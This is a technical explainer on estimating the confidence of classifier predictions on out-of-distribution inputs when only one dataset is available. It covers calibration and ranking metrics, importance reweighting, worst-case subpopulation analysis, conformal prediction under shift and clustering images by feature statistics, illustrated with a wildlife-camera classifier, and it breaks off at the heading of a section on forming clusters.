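# Confidence estimation on out-of-distribution inputs when only one dataset is available

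## What confidence estimation is and how it is scored

Confidence estimation is the task of judging how likely each prediction of a machine-learning model is to be correct. An overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show which 5% of predictions are wrong. A confidence estimator scores every prediction, so that a system can act on the high-scoring ones and pass the rest to a person or a back-up sensor. Researchers usually motivate the work with medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and nuclear plants, where an unnoticed error can do real harm. The scores tend to become unreliable on inputs unlike the data used to build the model and the estimator. Training an estimator to handle such inputs, or even testing whether it can, requires data from at least two distributions, but a developer often has only one dataset.

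Suppose a nature reserve has a classifier that sorts photographs from automatic cameras into four kinds of animal: deer, fox, wildcat and domestic cat. Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, call such a classifier the task model, meaning the model whose predictions are being judged. If a ranger has labelled a photograph, the prediction gets a correctness label, which is 1 if it matches the ranger's label and 0 if it doesn't. The confidence estimator has to predict the correctness label for photographs no ranger has looked at. This label depends on both the photograph and the classifier. A better classifier turns some of the zeros into ones, so the estimator faces a different problem on the same photographs. It also makes zeros scarce, which causes trouble in training.

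### Where the score comes from

The cheapest score is already inside the classifier. Its last layer outputs one raw number per class, a logit $z_k$, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the prediction, and that probability can serve as the confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made this score the standard baseline, but also showed that it is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their classifier's wrong predictions had a mean probability of 80%. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a probability of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed these high values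 to the exponential in the formula, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. The score was still useful because wrong predictions tended to score lower than correct ones.

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to score its predictions. Corbière, Thome and colleagues built one called ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). They argue that the highest class probability is high by construction, because it is the largest of the class probabilities whether or not the prediction is right. They looked instead at the True Class Probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to the photograph's actual class. If the classifier calls a wildcat a domestic cat with probability 0.7 and gives "wildcat" 0.2, the highest class probability is 0.7 and the True Class Probability is 0.2.

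If the True Class Probability is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have as high a probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because the largest of K probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/K. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With four classes, this range is 0.25 to 0.5. A True Class Probability of 0.4 gives a right prediction if the other classes have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but a wrong one if another class has 0.45. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong predictions in the range between 1/K and 1/2.

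Computing the True Class Probability requires the true label, so ConfidNet learns to estimate the probability instead. It passes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer through five further layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The first phase of training freezes the classifier and minimises the squared difference between this number and the True Class Probability over the training images. The second phase fine-tunes a copy of the classifier's feature-extracting layers for the confidence task, leaving the original classifier and its predictions unchanged. The True Class Probability is in effect a graded version of the correctness label. Corbière and colleagues also trained the network on the correctness label itself, which is 1 or 0, and this worked somewhat less well on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the graded target carries more information when errors are few.

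Post-hoc calibrators adjust an existing confidence score. One of them, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. The developer picks the T that makes the true labels of a held-out set most probable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found this surprisingly effective on most of its datasets. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a larger T makes them less extreme. The fitted T is typically above 1 because neural networks are commonly overconfident, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains. The predictions stay the same because dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest.

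Corbière and colleagues add that temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the scores, and so cannot help to separate errors from correct predictions. This is exactly true with two classes but only roughly true with four. For example, a photograph with logits 1, 0, −10 and −10, where only two classes are plausible, has a highest probability of 0.73, and one with logits 2.2, 0, 0 and 0 has a highest probability of 0.75. At T = 2 these fall to 0.62 and 0.50, which reverses their order.

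Isotonic regression takes the finished score and fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the position and height of the steps to minimise the squared distance to the correctness labels of the held-out set. It can merge neighbouring scores into ties but cannot reverse their order. Guo and colleagues state that all such methods assume the held-out data and the later test data come from the same distribution. When they don't, the recalibrated scores can be badly overconfident, as Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) found in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*.

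### When the photographs change

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the data used to build the model or the estimator. The distributions can differ in several ways. Tomani and colleagues write the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y as π(Y|X)π(X), where π(X) describes how often each input occurs and π(Y|X) describes how the label depends on the input.

In a covariate shift, π(X) changes but π(Y|X) stays the same. If the reserve buys infrared cameras, the photographs look different, but the correct label for a photograph of a fox is still "fox". The classifier can still get worse, because it learned the relation between picture and animal only approximately, and mostly from daylight pictures.

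In a label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. For example, a hard winter drives deer into the valley, and their share of the photographs doubles. This also changes the mix of inputs, and a blurred brown shape is more likely to be a deer than it was in summer. A confidence score fitted in summer is therefore inaccurate, even if image quality hasn't changed.

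In a concept shift, the relation π(Y|X) itself changes. For example, the reserve might decide after a genetic survey that a common type of striped cat counts as domestic. The photographs do not change, so a score that depends only on the photograph stays the same even though the correctness label has flipped.

In practice, several kinds of shift often occur together. The chest X-ray and retina datasets in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) each combine new scanners, new patient populations and a different rate of disease. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes new-class shift, where the input belongs to none of the training classes. For example, if a classifier has no wolf class, any label it gives a photo of a wolf is wrong.

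Whether an input is out-of-distribution and whether the prediction on it is wrong are separate questions, though the wolf example can make them look like one. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept them separate but used the same softmax score for both. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a deer photographed by the new infrared camera but mistakes a blurred fox from an old camera for a domestic cat. An estimator that flags only the deer has correctly detected the out-of-distribution image, but it is a bad confidence estimator because it flagged the correct prediction and accepted the wrong one.

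Jaeger and colleagues argue that the stated purpose of much research on out-of-distribution detection is to catch a classifier's errors, but its tests reward a method for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. They also point out that "foreign" is not clearly defined under covariate shift, whereas a prediction with a known true label is either right or wrong. In their experiments, methods from out-of-distribution detection did best when the test images came from an unrelated dataset, and did clearly worse than softmax baselines on covariate shifts. ConfidNet did not generalise well either. No method they tested beat the highest class probability across a realistic range of shifts.

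### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose the estimator scores ten photographs. It gives five of them 0.9, and the classifier is right on four of those. It gives the other five 0.6, and the classifier is right on two.

Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether the scores are true as probabilities. Calibration, in the example Guo and colleagues give, means that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 are correct. ECE sorts the n predictions into bins $B_m$ by score and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

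$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here the gaps are 0.1 (0.9 stated, 0.8 achieved) and 0.2 (0.6 stated, 0.4 achieved), and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.15. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can affect the result. If four of the five predictions at 0.6 had been correct, two bins would still give 0.15, but one wide bin would give 0.05, because overconfidence in one group would partly cancel underconfidence in the other.

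The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the correctness label. The four correct predictions at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the error at 0.9 contributes 0.81, the two correct ones at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three errors there 0.36 each. That adds up to 2.25, or 0.225 per prediction. Lower is better, and the best score to give, on average, is the true probability of being correct. (Jaeger and colleagues use a version that sums over all the classes, so its values are not comparable with these.)

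AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the confidence scores rank the predictions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Six correct and four wrong predictions make 24 pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in 12 of them, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

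AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are the positive class, and it suits cases where errors are rare. The user flags predictions from the lowest score upwards and, at each cut-off, computes the precision (the share of flagged predictions that are errors) and the recall (the share of all errors that are flagged). Flagging the five photographs scored 0.6 gives precision 0.6 and recall 0.75, and flagging all ten gives precision 0.4 and recall 1. Multiplying each precision by the increase in recall at that cut-off and summing the results gives an AUPR-Error of 0.55.

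Random scores would get an AUPR-Error of about 0.4 there, which is the share of errors in the data. Because this baseline changes with the error rate, comparing AUPR-Error across datasets can be misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel report 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes. But only 5% of the predictions were wrong on CIFAR-10, compared with 21% on CIFAR-100, and AUROC was higher on CIFAR-10, at 93% against 87%.

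The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of errors that pass when the threshold is set so that at least 95% of correct predictions pass. In the ten-photograph example, the threshold has to drop to 0.6, and every error passes. Real estimators do better, though perhaps less well than their AUROC suggests. Corbière and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, using ConfidNet instead of the highest class probability raised AUROC from 91.5% to 92.1% and AUPR-Error from 45.4% to 49.9%, and lowered the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate from 47.5% to 44.9%.

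All of this assumes that a prediction is either right or wrong. A depth model, which predicts the distance to every pixel of an image, is always off by some amount. Qu and colleagues, following earlier work on depth, count a pixel as correct if the prediction is within 25% of the true distance, so that AUROC can be used. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) needs no cut-off. Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* for models that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. Yu, Franchi and Aldea (2021) used it in *SLURP* to score a side network that predicts a depth map's error at each pixel from the image and the finished map.

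The procedure removes the pixels with the highest estimated uncertainty in steps (5% at a time in Yu and colleagues' work) and records the mean error of the rest after each step. It then repeats this with an oracle that removes pixels in order of their true error. The sparsification error at each step is the difference between the two means, and AUSE is the area under that difference as the removed fraction goes from 0 to 1. Subtracting the oracle curve matters because each depth or motion model makes different errors, so the raw curves are not comparable between models.

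An estimator ranks four pixels with errors of 4, 2, 1 and 1 metres, and wrongly rates the 2-metre pixel most uncertain and the 4-metre pixel second. The oracle removes the 4-metre pixel first, which leaves a mean error of 1.33 metres, while the estimator removes the 2-metre pixel, which leaves 2 metres. After two removals, both have a mean error of 1 metre. The gap of 0.67 metres spans a quarter of the removal range, so the AUSE is about 0.17. A perfect ranking gives an AUSE of 0, however large the errors are.

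### Calibration and ranking are different properties

AUSE and AUROC measure ranking, ECE measures calibration, and the Brier score mixes the two. Changing the scores on the same ten photographs, without touching the predictions, pulls them apart:

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group of five, 0.6 for the other | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 for the same groups | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
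| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for every correct prediction, 0.2 for every error | 0.50 | 0.310 | 1.00 |

Fitting isotonic regression to these ten photographs would produce the scores of 0.8 and 0.4. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the estimator is no better than before at telling errors from correct predictions. Giving every photograph 0.6, the classifier's overall accuracy, is also perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which photographs a ranger should check. The scores of 0.3 and 0.2 would find every error, but they are very badly calibrated and have the worst Brier score of all.

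Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone who only wants a cut-off needs ranking alone, because they can choose a threshold on labelled held-out data that filters out, say, 20% of cases, without ever reading the scores as probabilities. A ranger who sees "0.9" and acts on it needs calibration, and so does anyone who averages the scores to estimate the classifier's accuracy. The original scores, for example, average 0.75, but the true accuracy is 0.6.

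However, a threshold may still fail on new inputs even when the confidence scores rank predictions well. Jaeger and colleagues set a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 to keep the error rate among accepted predictions at or below 15%. The error rate stayed within that limit on test images from the same distribution, but began to exceed it once they corrupted the images.

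## What one dataset can and cannot show about other inputs

A confidence estimator is usually tested on labelled data set aside at random. This can't show how well the estimator works under a shift, because a random split gives both parts the same distribution. For example, if the reserve's camera lenses got dirtier over the year, shuffling would put blurred photographs into both parts in equal proportion. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, describe random splitting as artificially enforcing exchangeability, meaning that the examples would be just as probable in any other order. They argue that standard validation therefore overstates performance on future data. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* that cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every example is used for testing,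 rests on the same assumption.

### Why two differing sets are hard to get

A developer could instead split the dataset by source, for example by training on data from some cameras and testing on data from others. That requires a record of the source, which many datasets lack. Domain generalization, the field that trains models for environments absent from the training data, usually starts with such a record. In Duan and colleagues' definition, the training data consist of K source domains with different distributions, so an undivided dataset has K = 1.

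Even a good record covers only differences that have already arisen. Duan and colleagues describe an online retailer that built a model in September 2013 to predict which new customers wouldn't buy again within a year. Because that outcome takes a year to observe, the training data ended with customers from September 2012. The following month the retailer, whose earlier offers had been discounts of 20% or less, launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, so no split of the training data could have contained customers attracted by it. On customers who arrived after the change, a neural network's AUROC for this prediction fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

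Developers can also invent a shift, but they have a huge number to choose from. Each of the D numbers in an input can go up or down, so Tomani and colleagues count $2^D$ directions in which the input can drift, and the drift can be any size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D is 3,072 and $2^D$ has 925 digits. Drift in most of these directions looks like random speckle that no camera would produce, but developers still have to guess which few directions matter.

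The estimator also has few errors to learn from, because the task model makes few wrong predictions on data it has already fitted. Qu and colleagues cite classifiers with over 99% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and over 93% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the training images is usually higher still. If the wildlife classifier gets 99.5% of its 10,000 training photographs right, the estimator has 50 errors to learn from, and splitting the data in two leaves about 25 in each part. Qu and colleagues warn that an estimator trained on such imbalanced labels tends to be overconfident about wrong predictions. Holding some photographs out of the classifier's training supplies more errors, and more typical ones, but leaves the classifier with less training data.

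The last difficulty is that removing one kind of input also changes other properties of the training data. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 held-out photographs were taken at night, and the classifier gets 400 of those wrong and 400 of the 8,000 daytime ones. A developer who trains the estimator on the daytime photographs and tests it on the night ones removes a fifth of the training data but half of the errors, so the error rate in training drops from 8% to 5%. This also removes most of the photographs of foxes, because foxes come out at night. If the estimator then does badly, the cause could be the darkness, the smaller training set, the missing errors or the missing foxes. Removing 2,000 random photographs instead would show the effect of size alone, but it would not separate the other three causes.

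The classifier's training data also matters. If it included night photographs, they are new only to the estimator. Retraining the classifier without them makes them new to both, but it also changes the correctness labels that the estimator has to learn to predict.

It is much easier to make two parts of the dataset differ in their error rates than in their inputs, because a developer can choose how many wrong predictions to draw for each part. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that input distributions are harder to characterise, and they cluster the inputs to find parts that differ.

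### What reweighting can imitate

One dataset can still say a good deal about some shifts. Let $p(x)$ be the density of inputs in the dataset and $q(x)$ their density after the shift, and give each example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Let $\ell$ be any loss that is an average over predictions, such as the Brier score. Its mean after the shift is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int q(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\,dx = \int p(x)\,w(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p[w(X)\,\ell]$$

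So a weighted average over the old data equals the plain average over the new data when two conditions hold. First, the chance that the prediction on a given input is correct must stay the same, as it does in a covariate shift with an unchanged classifier. Second, $p(x)$ must be above zero wherever $q(x)$ is, because the weight divides by $p(x)$. The region where $p(x)$ is above zero is the support of the data.

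Suppose half of the photographs come from open meadow, where the classifier is right 95% of the time, and half from dense wood, where it is right 65% of the time. The estimator gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8. Overall accuracy is also 80%, so the scores look perfectly calibrated on any random held-out set. If the reserve then moves its cameras so that 90% of the photographs come from the wood, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 95% = 68%, while the scores stay at 0.8.

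Weighting each wood photograph in the original data by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each meadow photograph by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 would have predicted the 68% accuracy exactly. An estimator that gave confidence 0.95 to meadow photographs and 0.65 to wood photographs would have stayed calibrated at any mixture of the two. In principle, then, a single dataset is enough to learn scores that stay calibrated under any reweighting of its groups. But the estimator is not given a list of the groups that matter, and the dataset may contain few examples of some of them.

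Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for how much data a reweighting leaves, the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

With 500 photographs from each habitat, weighting for the shift to 90% wood reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 610. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs had come from the wood, each of those would need a weight of 90, and the effective sample size would be about 12. The estimate would then be close to useless, even though the support condition would still hold.

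### What lies outside the data

No amount of data from a distribution can show how accurate a classifier is on inputs outside that distribution's support. Two reserves could be identical except that the classifier gets every infrared photograph right in one and wrong in the other. A dataset without infrared photographs is equally probable in both, so any method that relies on that dataset alone will give an infrared photograph the same score in both. If the score is $s$, it is too low by $1-s$ in the first reserve and too high by $s$ in the second, so in one of them it is off by at least 0.5.

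An estimator outputs a number for an infrared photograph, and the number may be good. But it depends on an assumption, such as that the classifier makes similar mistakes on pictures with similar outlines, and the daylight photographs can't confirm that this holds for infrared. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) explain in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that a developer with a single dataset can change how often events occur, but can't evaluate situations that the data never contained. In their example, data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care can't occur in an emergency department.

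The retailer's case violated both conditions. A plot of customers from before and after the campaign showed limited overlap. Some features had also changed meaning. Customers who were emailed large discounts had been more likely to leave before the campaign, but were less likely to leave afterwards. Weighting the old customers to resemble the new ones would have kept the old relation, so the predictions would have wrongly linked large discounts to a higher chance of leaving.

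### The worst part of the dataset

Reweighting needs a particular $q$, and a developer usually doesn't know which shift is coming. One answer is to look for the worst shift of a given size. Suppose the photographs fall into three groups by how far the animal is from the camera:

| Distance | Share of photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 60% | 2% |
| Middle | 30% | 10% |
| Far | 10% | 40% |

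The mean error rate is 1.2 + 3 + 4 = 8.2%. The worst fifth of the photographs consists of the whole far group, which makes up a tenth of the photographs, and another tenth from the middle group. The error rate in that fifth is (0.1 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%) / 0.2 = 25%. The overall error rate will therefore be at most 25% in any future mixture where no group exceeds five times its present share, provided that the error rate within each group stays the same.

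Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) make this general in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The developer chooses attributes Z, such as distance or time of day, and a minimum size $\alpha$. A subpopulation Q counts if the data are a mixture of Q and something else, with Q making up at least the share $\alpha$. That is the same as allowing any weights up to $1/\alpha$. If $\mu(Z)$ is the mean loss among examples with attributes Z, the worst subpopulation has the loss

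$$W_\alpha = \inf_\eta \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\,0)\bigr] + \eta \right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the smallest value that $\mu(Z)$ exceeds in at most a share $\alpha$ of the data. For the worst fifth, this value is 10%. Only the far group exceeds it, by 30 percentage points, so the result is 0.1 × 30% / 0.2 + 10% = 25%, as before.

A developer who can't settle on a size can set a limit on the loss and solve for $\alpha$. If the reserve tolerates 20% errors, the answer is 0.3, so every subpopulation that makes up at least 30% of the photographs stays within the limit. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness. The loss doesn't have to be the classifier's error rate. With the Brier score, the same calculation finds the photographs on which the confidence estimator does worst. (ECE doesn't fit directly, because it isn't an average over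 individual predictions.)

The error rate of the worst fifth depends heavily on the choice of Z. If the developer may select photographs by whether the prediction was wrong, the worst fifth contains all the errors, and its error rate is 8.2 / 20 = 41%. No plausible change in the reserve would select photographs this way. Z = distance gives 25%, but misses any problem unrelated to distance.

Subbaswamy and colleagues narrow the search further by fixing the distribution of some variables and letting only others vary. They used emergency patients from one hospital to estimate how well a sepsis diagnosis model would perform if doctors ordered a lab test differently for the same kinds of patients. The model's accuracy on the worst subsample fell as the subsample shrank. They then checked the result against a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of them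 instead of 11%. The worst subsample with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the first hospital's patients, and the model's accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to the estimate for that subsample. This is encouraging, but they compared only one pair of hospitals, both in the same network, and used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the subsample's size.

Li and colleagues tested whether worst-case loss helps to choose between models. They compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images, all with accuracy of about 60% on images up to 2013. On these images, a network trained with a penalty meant to make it stable across domains had the lowest average loss, but a model built on CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model reached 56% accuracy and the other three 51% to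 53%. In Africa, the hardest region, it reached 38% and the others 31% to 33%. Its mean loss, which rises sharply with confident mistakes, increased only from 2.78 to 2.84, while that of an ordinary network with the same starting loss increased to 3.50. Worst-case loss on the old images was therefore enough to pick the better model, although the model's advantage probably came from CLIP's much larger pretraining data.

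The loss on small subpopulations is hard to estimate. The mean loss $\mu(Z)$ can't be observed directly, so both methods train a model to predict the loss from the attributes, then average the highest predicted losses on other data and correct for the loss model's errors. Li and colleagues argue that the correction Subbaswamy and colleagues use is mistaken. The error bounds of Li and colleagues grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that the loss model may smooth over a rare region with high loss, which makes the estimated worst-case loss too low. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise estimates for small groups of patients, partly because few of them had the outcome being predicted.

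The size of the shift also has to be realistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) searches for the worst change in how doctors order tests. With no limit on the size of the change, the search produced a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. In Li and colleagues' data on the blood thinner warfarin, from 4,788 patients, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Whether a clinic should worry depends on whether such patients could ever make up most of its intake, and that can't be determined from the data.

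### Conformal prediction when the inputs shift

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, such as "wildcat or domestic cat", that is guaranteed, not just estimated, to contain the true label with a chosen probability. A larger set indicates less confidence.

For a 90% guarantee, the developer takes 99 labelled photographs that the classifier hasn't trained on and computes a nonconformity score for each, for example one minus the probability the classifier gives the true label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new photograph, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new photograph is exchangeable with the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the true label in the set. The guarantee holds even if the classifier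 is inaccurate, but the sets are then larger.

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over photographs. When far animals make up 10% of the photographs, a method that covers 95% of the near and middle animals and 45% of the far ones meets the guarantee exactly, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If far animals become more common, the method's coverage drops below 90%.

Tibshirani and colleagues fix this for covariate shifts by weighting each labelled photograph by $w(x)$. The threshold is then the score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new photograph's weight, which is assigned to an infinitely high score. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. For example, if the 99 old photographs have a total weight of 99 and the new one has a weight of 12, its share is 12/111, or 10.8%.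 The method therefore doesn't narrow down the label of an input that is common after the shift but very rare in the data, which is reasonable.

They demonstrated this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They created the shift by drawing test examples with probabilities that depended on two of the five inputs. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of unshifted test examples but only 82.2% of shifted ones. The correct weights raised coverage on the shifted examples to 90.8%. With these weights, coverage varied more across random splits of the data, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

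The price is that the method must know $w$, up to a constant factor. That means knowing the direction of the shift as well as its size. Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated $w$ by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and average coverage was 91.0%. But this takes a large set of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which a developer with one dataset doesn't have. It was also an easy case with five input variables, and even there a random forest was sometimes certain that an input was new, which gave an infinite weight until they capped its probabilities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that coverage is correct only if the covariate-shift assumption holds and the weights are exact or well approximated. (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes a version for label shift.)

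The new distribution must also be fixed in advance. If the reserve used its labelled photographs to decide where to put the next cameras, the new inputs would depend on the old data and the guarantee would no longer apply. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses methods for that case.

Cauchois and colleagues drop the requirement to know the direction. They argue that covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than other shifts, so their method asks only for a bound $\rho$ on how far the distribution may move. One of their measures of distance is half the average squared difference between the weights and 1. For the move from 50% to 90% wood, every weight differs from 1 by 0.8, so the distance is 0.32. A threshold that covers a share $\beta$ of the old data still covers at least

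$$\beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}$$

after any shift within the bound, or zero if this is negative. With $\rho$ = 0.32, a 90% threshold could fall to 66% coverage. To keep 90% in the worst case, the developer has to set the threshold at the 98.8th percentile of the old scores. A milder bound of 0.01 needs only about the 93.5th. These figures ignore a small correction for the finite number of labelled examples.

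The distance applies to the nonconformity scores, not the inputs, so the guarantee holds even for infrared photographs or a changed definition of "wildcat", as long as the distribution of scores moves by no more than $\rho$. However, checking that requires the true labels of the new photographs. The method is still subject to the limit of the support, because someone has to supply the missing knowledge as a single number, $\rho$.

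Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating $\rho$ from the dataset itself, and call their approach well-motivated but heuristic. They cut the held-out data into slices along many directions, find the slices with the worst coverage, and choose $\rho$ large enough to maintain coverage along most directions. They reason that future data may well vary as much as the present data do. They tried the method on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) that other researchers had built by carefully repeating the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets covered more in every case and were not much larger.

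The new images still closely resembled the old ones, so this was a fairly easy test. The estimate also depends on the smallest slice allowed, which was a third of the data in the synthetic experiments. In a slice that large, the far animals from the example above can make up at most 30% of the photographs. The resulting $\rho$ may be too small for a year when most of the animals are far from the camera, even though the dataset contains some.

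## Dividing the dataset by clustering its inputs

If a reserve never recorded which camera took each photograph, clustering can still separate daylight pictures from infrared ones, or sharp pictures from blurred ones. The developer turns each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers describing it, and groups similar vectors into clusters. Each whole cluster goes to one side of the split, because dividing a cluster would put photographs very similar to the training ones into the test set. The developer looks for an assignment of clusters that gives both sides a usable size and, in most methods, the same mix of classes.

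How the two sides differ depends mostly on what the vectors describe. The sides will differ in lighting if the vectors describe lighting, and in species if they describe the animal.

### Describing the style of an image

Qu and colleagues describe each image by its convolutional feature statistics. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. The statistics are the mean and standard deviation of each channel over all its positions. For a channel with H rows, W columns and values $x_{hw}$, they are

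$$\mu = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} x_{hw}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(x_{hw}-\mu)^2}$$

Take a 2×2 channel with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7. The mean is 4, the squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the standard deviation is √5, or 2.24. Adding 10 to every value, as a brighter picture might do for a filter that responds to brightness, raises the mean to 14 but leaves the standard deviation alone. Doubling every value doubles both. Rearranging the four values changes neither. The statistics therefore record how much of each pattern an image contains but not where it is, so they capture style, such as lighting and texture, more than layout. (This holds for the positions within a channel. Shuffling the pixels of the photograph itself would destroy the edges that the filters respond to.)

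The idea comes from style transfer, which redraws one image, such as a photograph, in the style of another, such as a painting. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) describes the original method, which summarises style with Gram matrices. Each entry in a Gram matrix is the product of two channels' values at the same position, averaged over all positions. The entry for the channel above with itself is (1 + 9 + 25 + 49)/4 = 21, which is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, 16 + 5.

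*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proved that matching Gram matrices is a way of matching the distribution of the network's responses, with each position treated as a separate sample. Matching only the mean and standard deviation of each channel also transferred style reasonably well. The paper suggested thinking of an image's style as a domain.

There is some direct evidence that these statistics follow style. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) compared them at a randomly chosen layer and found relatively large differences between clean and corrupted images, whether or not the content was the same. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) cites an earlier finding that recomputing such statistics on images from a new domain reduces the harm from the shift. Both results are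 for statistics computed over many images, so differences in content largely average out. The statistics of a single photograph probably depend more on its content.

Matsuura and Harada (2020), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, used the statistics to divide a dataset into latent domains, which are groups of examples that each have their own distribution but that nobody has labelled as groups. An image search for "dog", for example, returns close-ups of faces, photographs of dogs outdoors and drawings. Matsuura and Harada assumed that an image's latent domain is reflected in its style, though they acknowledged that background and pose could matter too. They joined the means and standard deviations from two early layers into one vector per image and clustered the vectors.

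They tried this on PACS, which contains seven kinds of object shown as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They hid the domain labels of three of these styles and formed three clusters, which matched the hidden domains well and the kinds of object hardly at all. They then trained a classifier to ignore the differences between clusters and tested it on the fourth style. Averaged over the four choices of test style, accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 74.1% using the true domain labels and 72.3% with ordinary training. Clustering by a layer's raw outputs instead gave only 72.5%, so the gain depended on clustering by the statistics.

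PACS is an easy case because a sketch and a photograph differ in almost every texture. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, the same method raised accuracy from 73.4% to at most 73.9%. The differences between a reserve's cameras are probably more like the differences between the VLCS collections.

In *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation (Supplementary)*, Qu, Li and colleagues cluster images in the same way but take the statistics from every convolutional layer of the confidence estimator. Statistics from deep layers may reflect an image's content as well as its style. If a deep channel responds to antlers, its mean measures how much antler the photograph contains, wherever the deer is standing. Qu and colleagues show sample pictures from the clusters as evidence that they differ in style, but do not report how closely the clusters match the classes.

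### Forming the clusters

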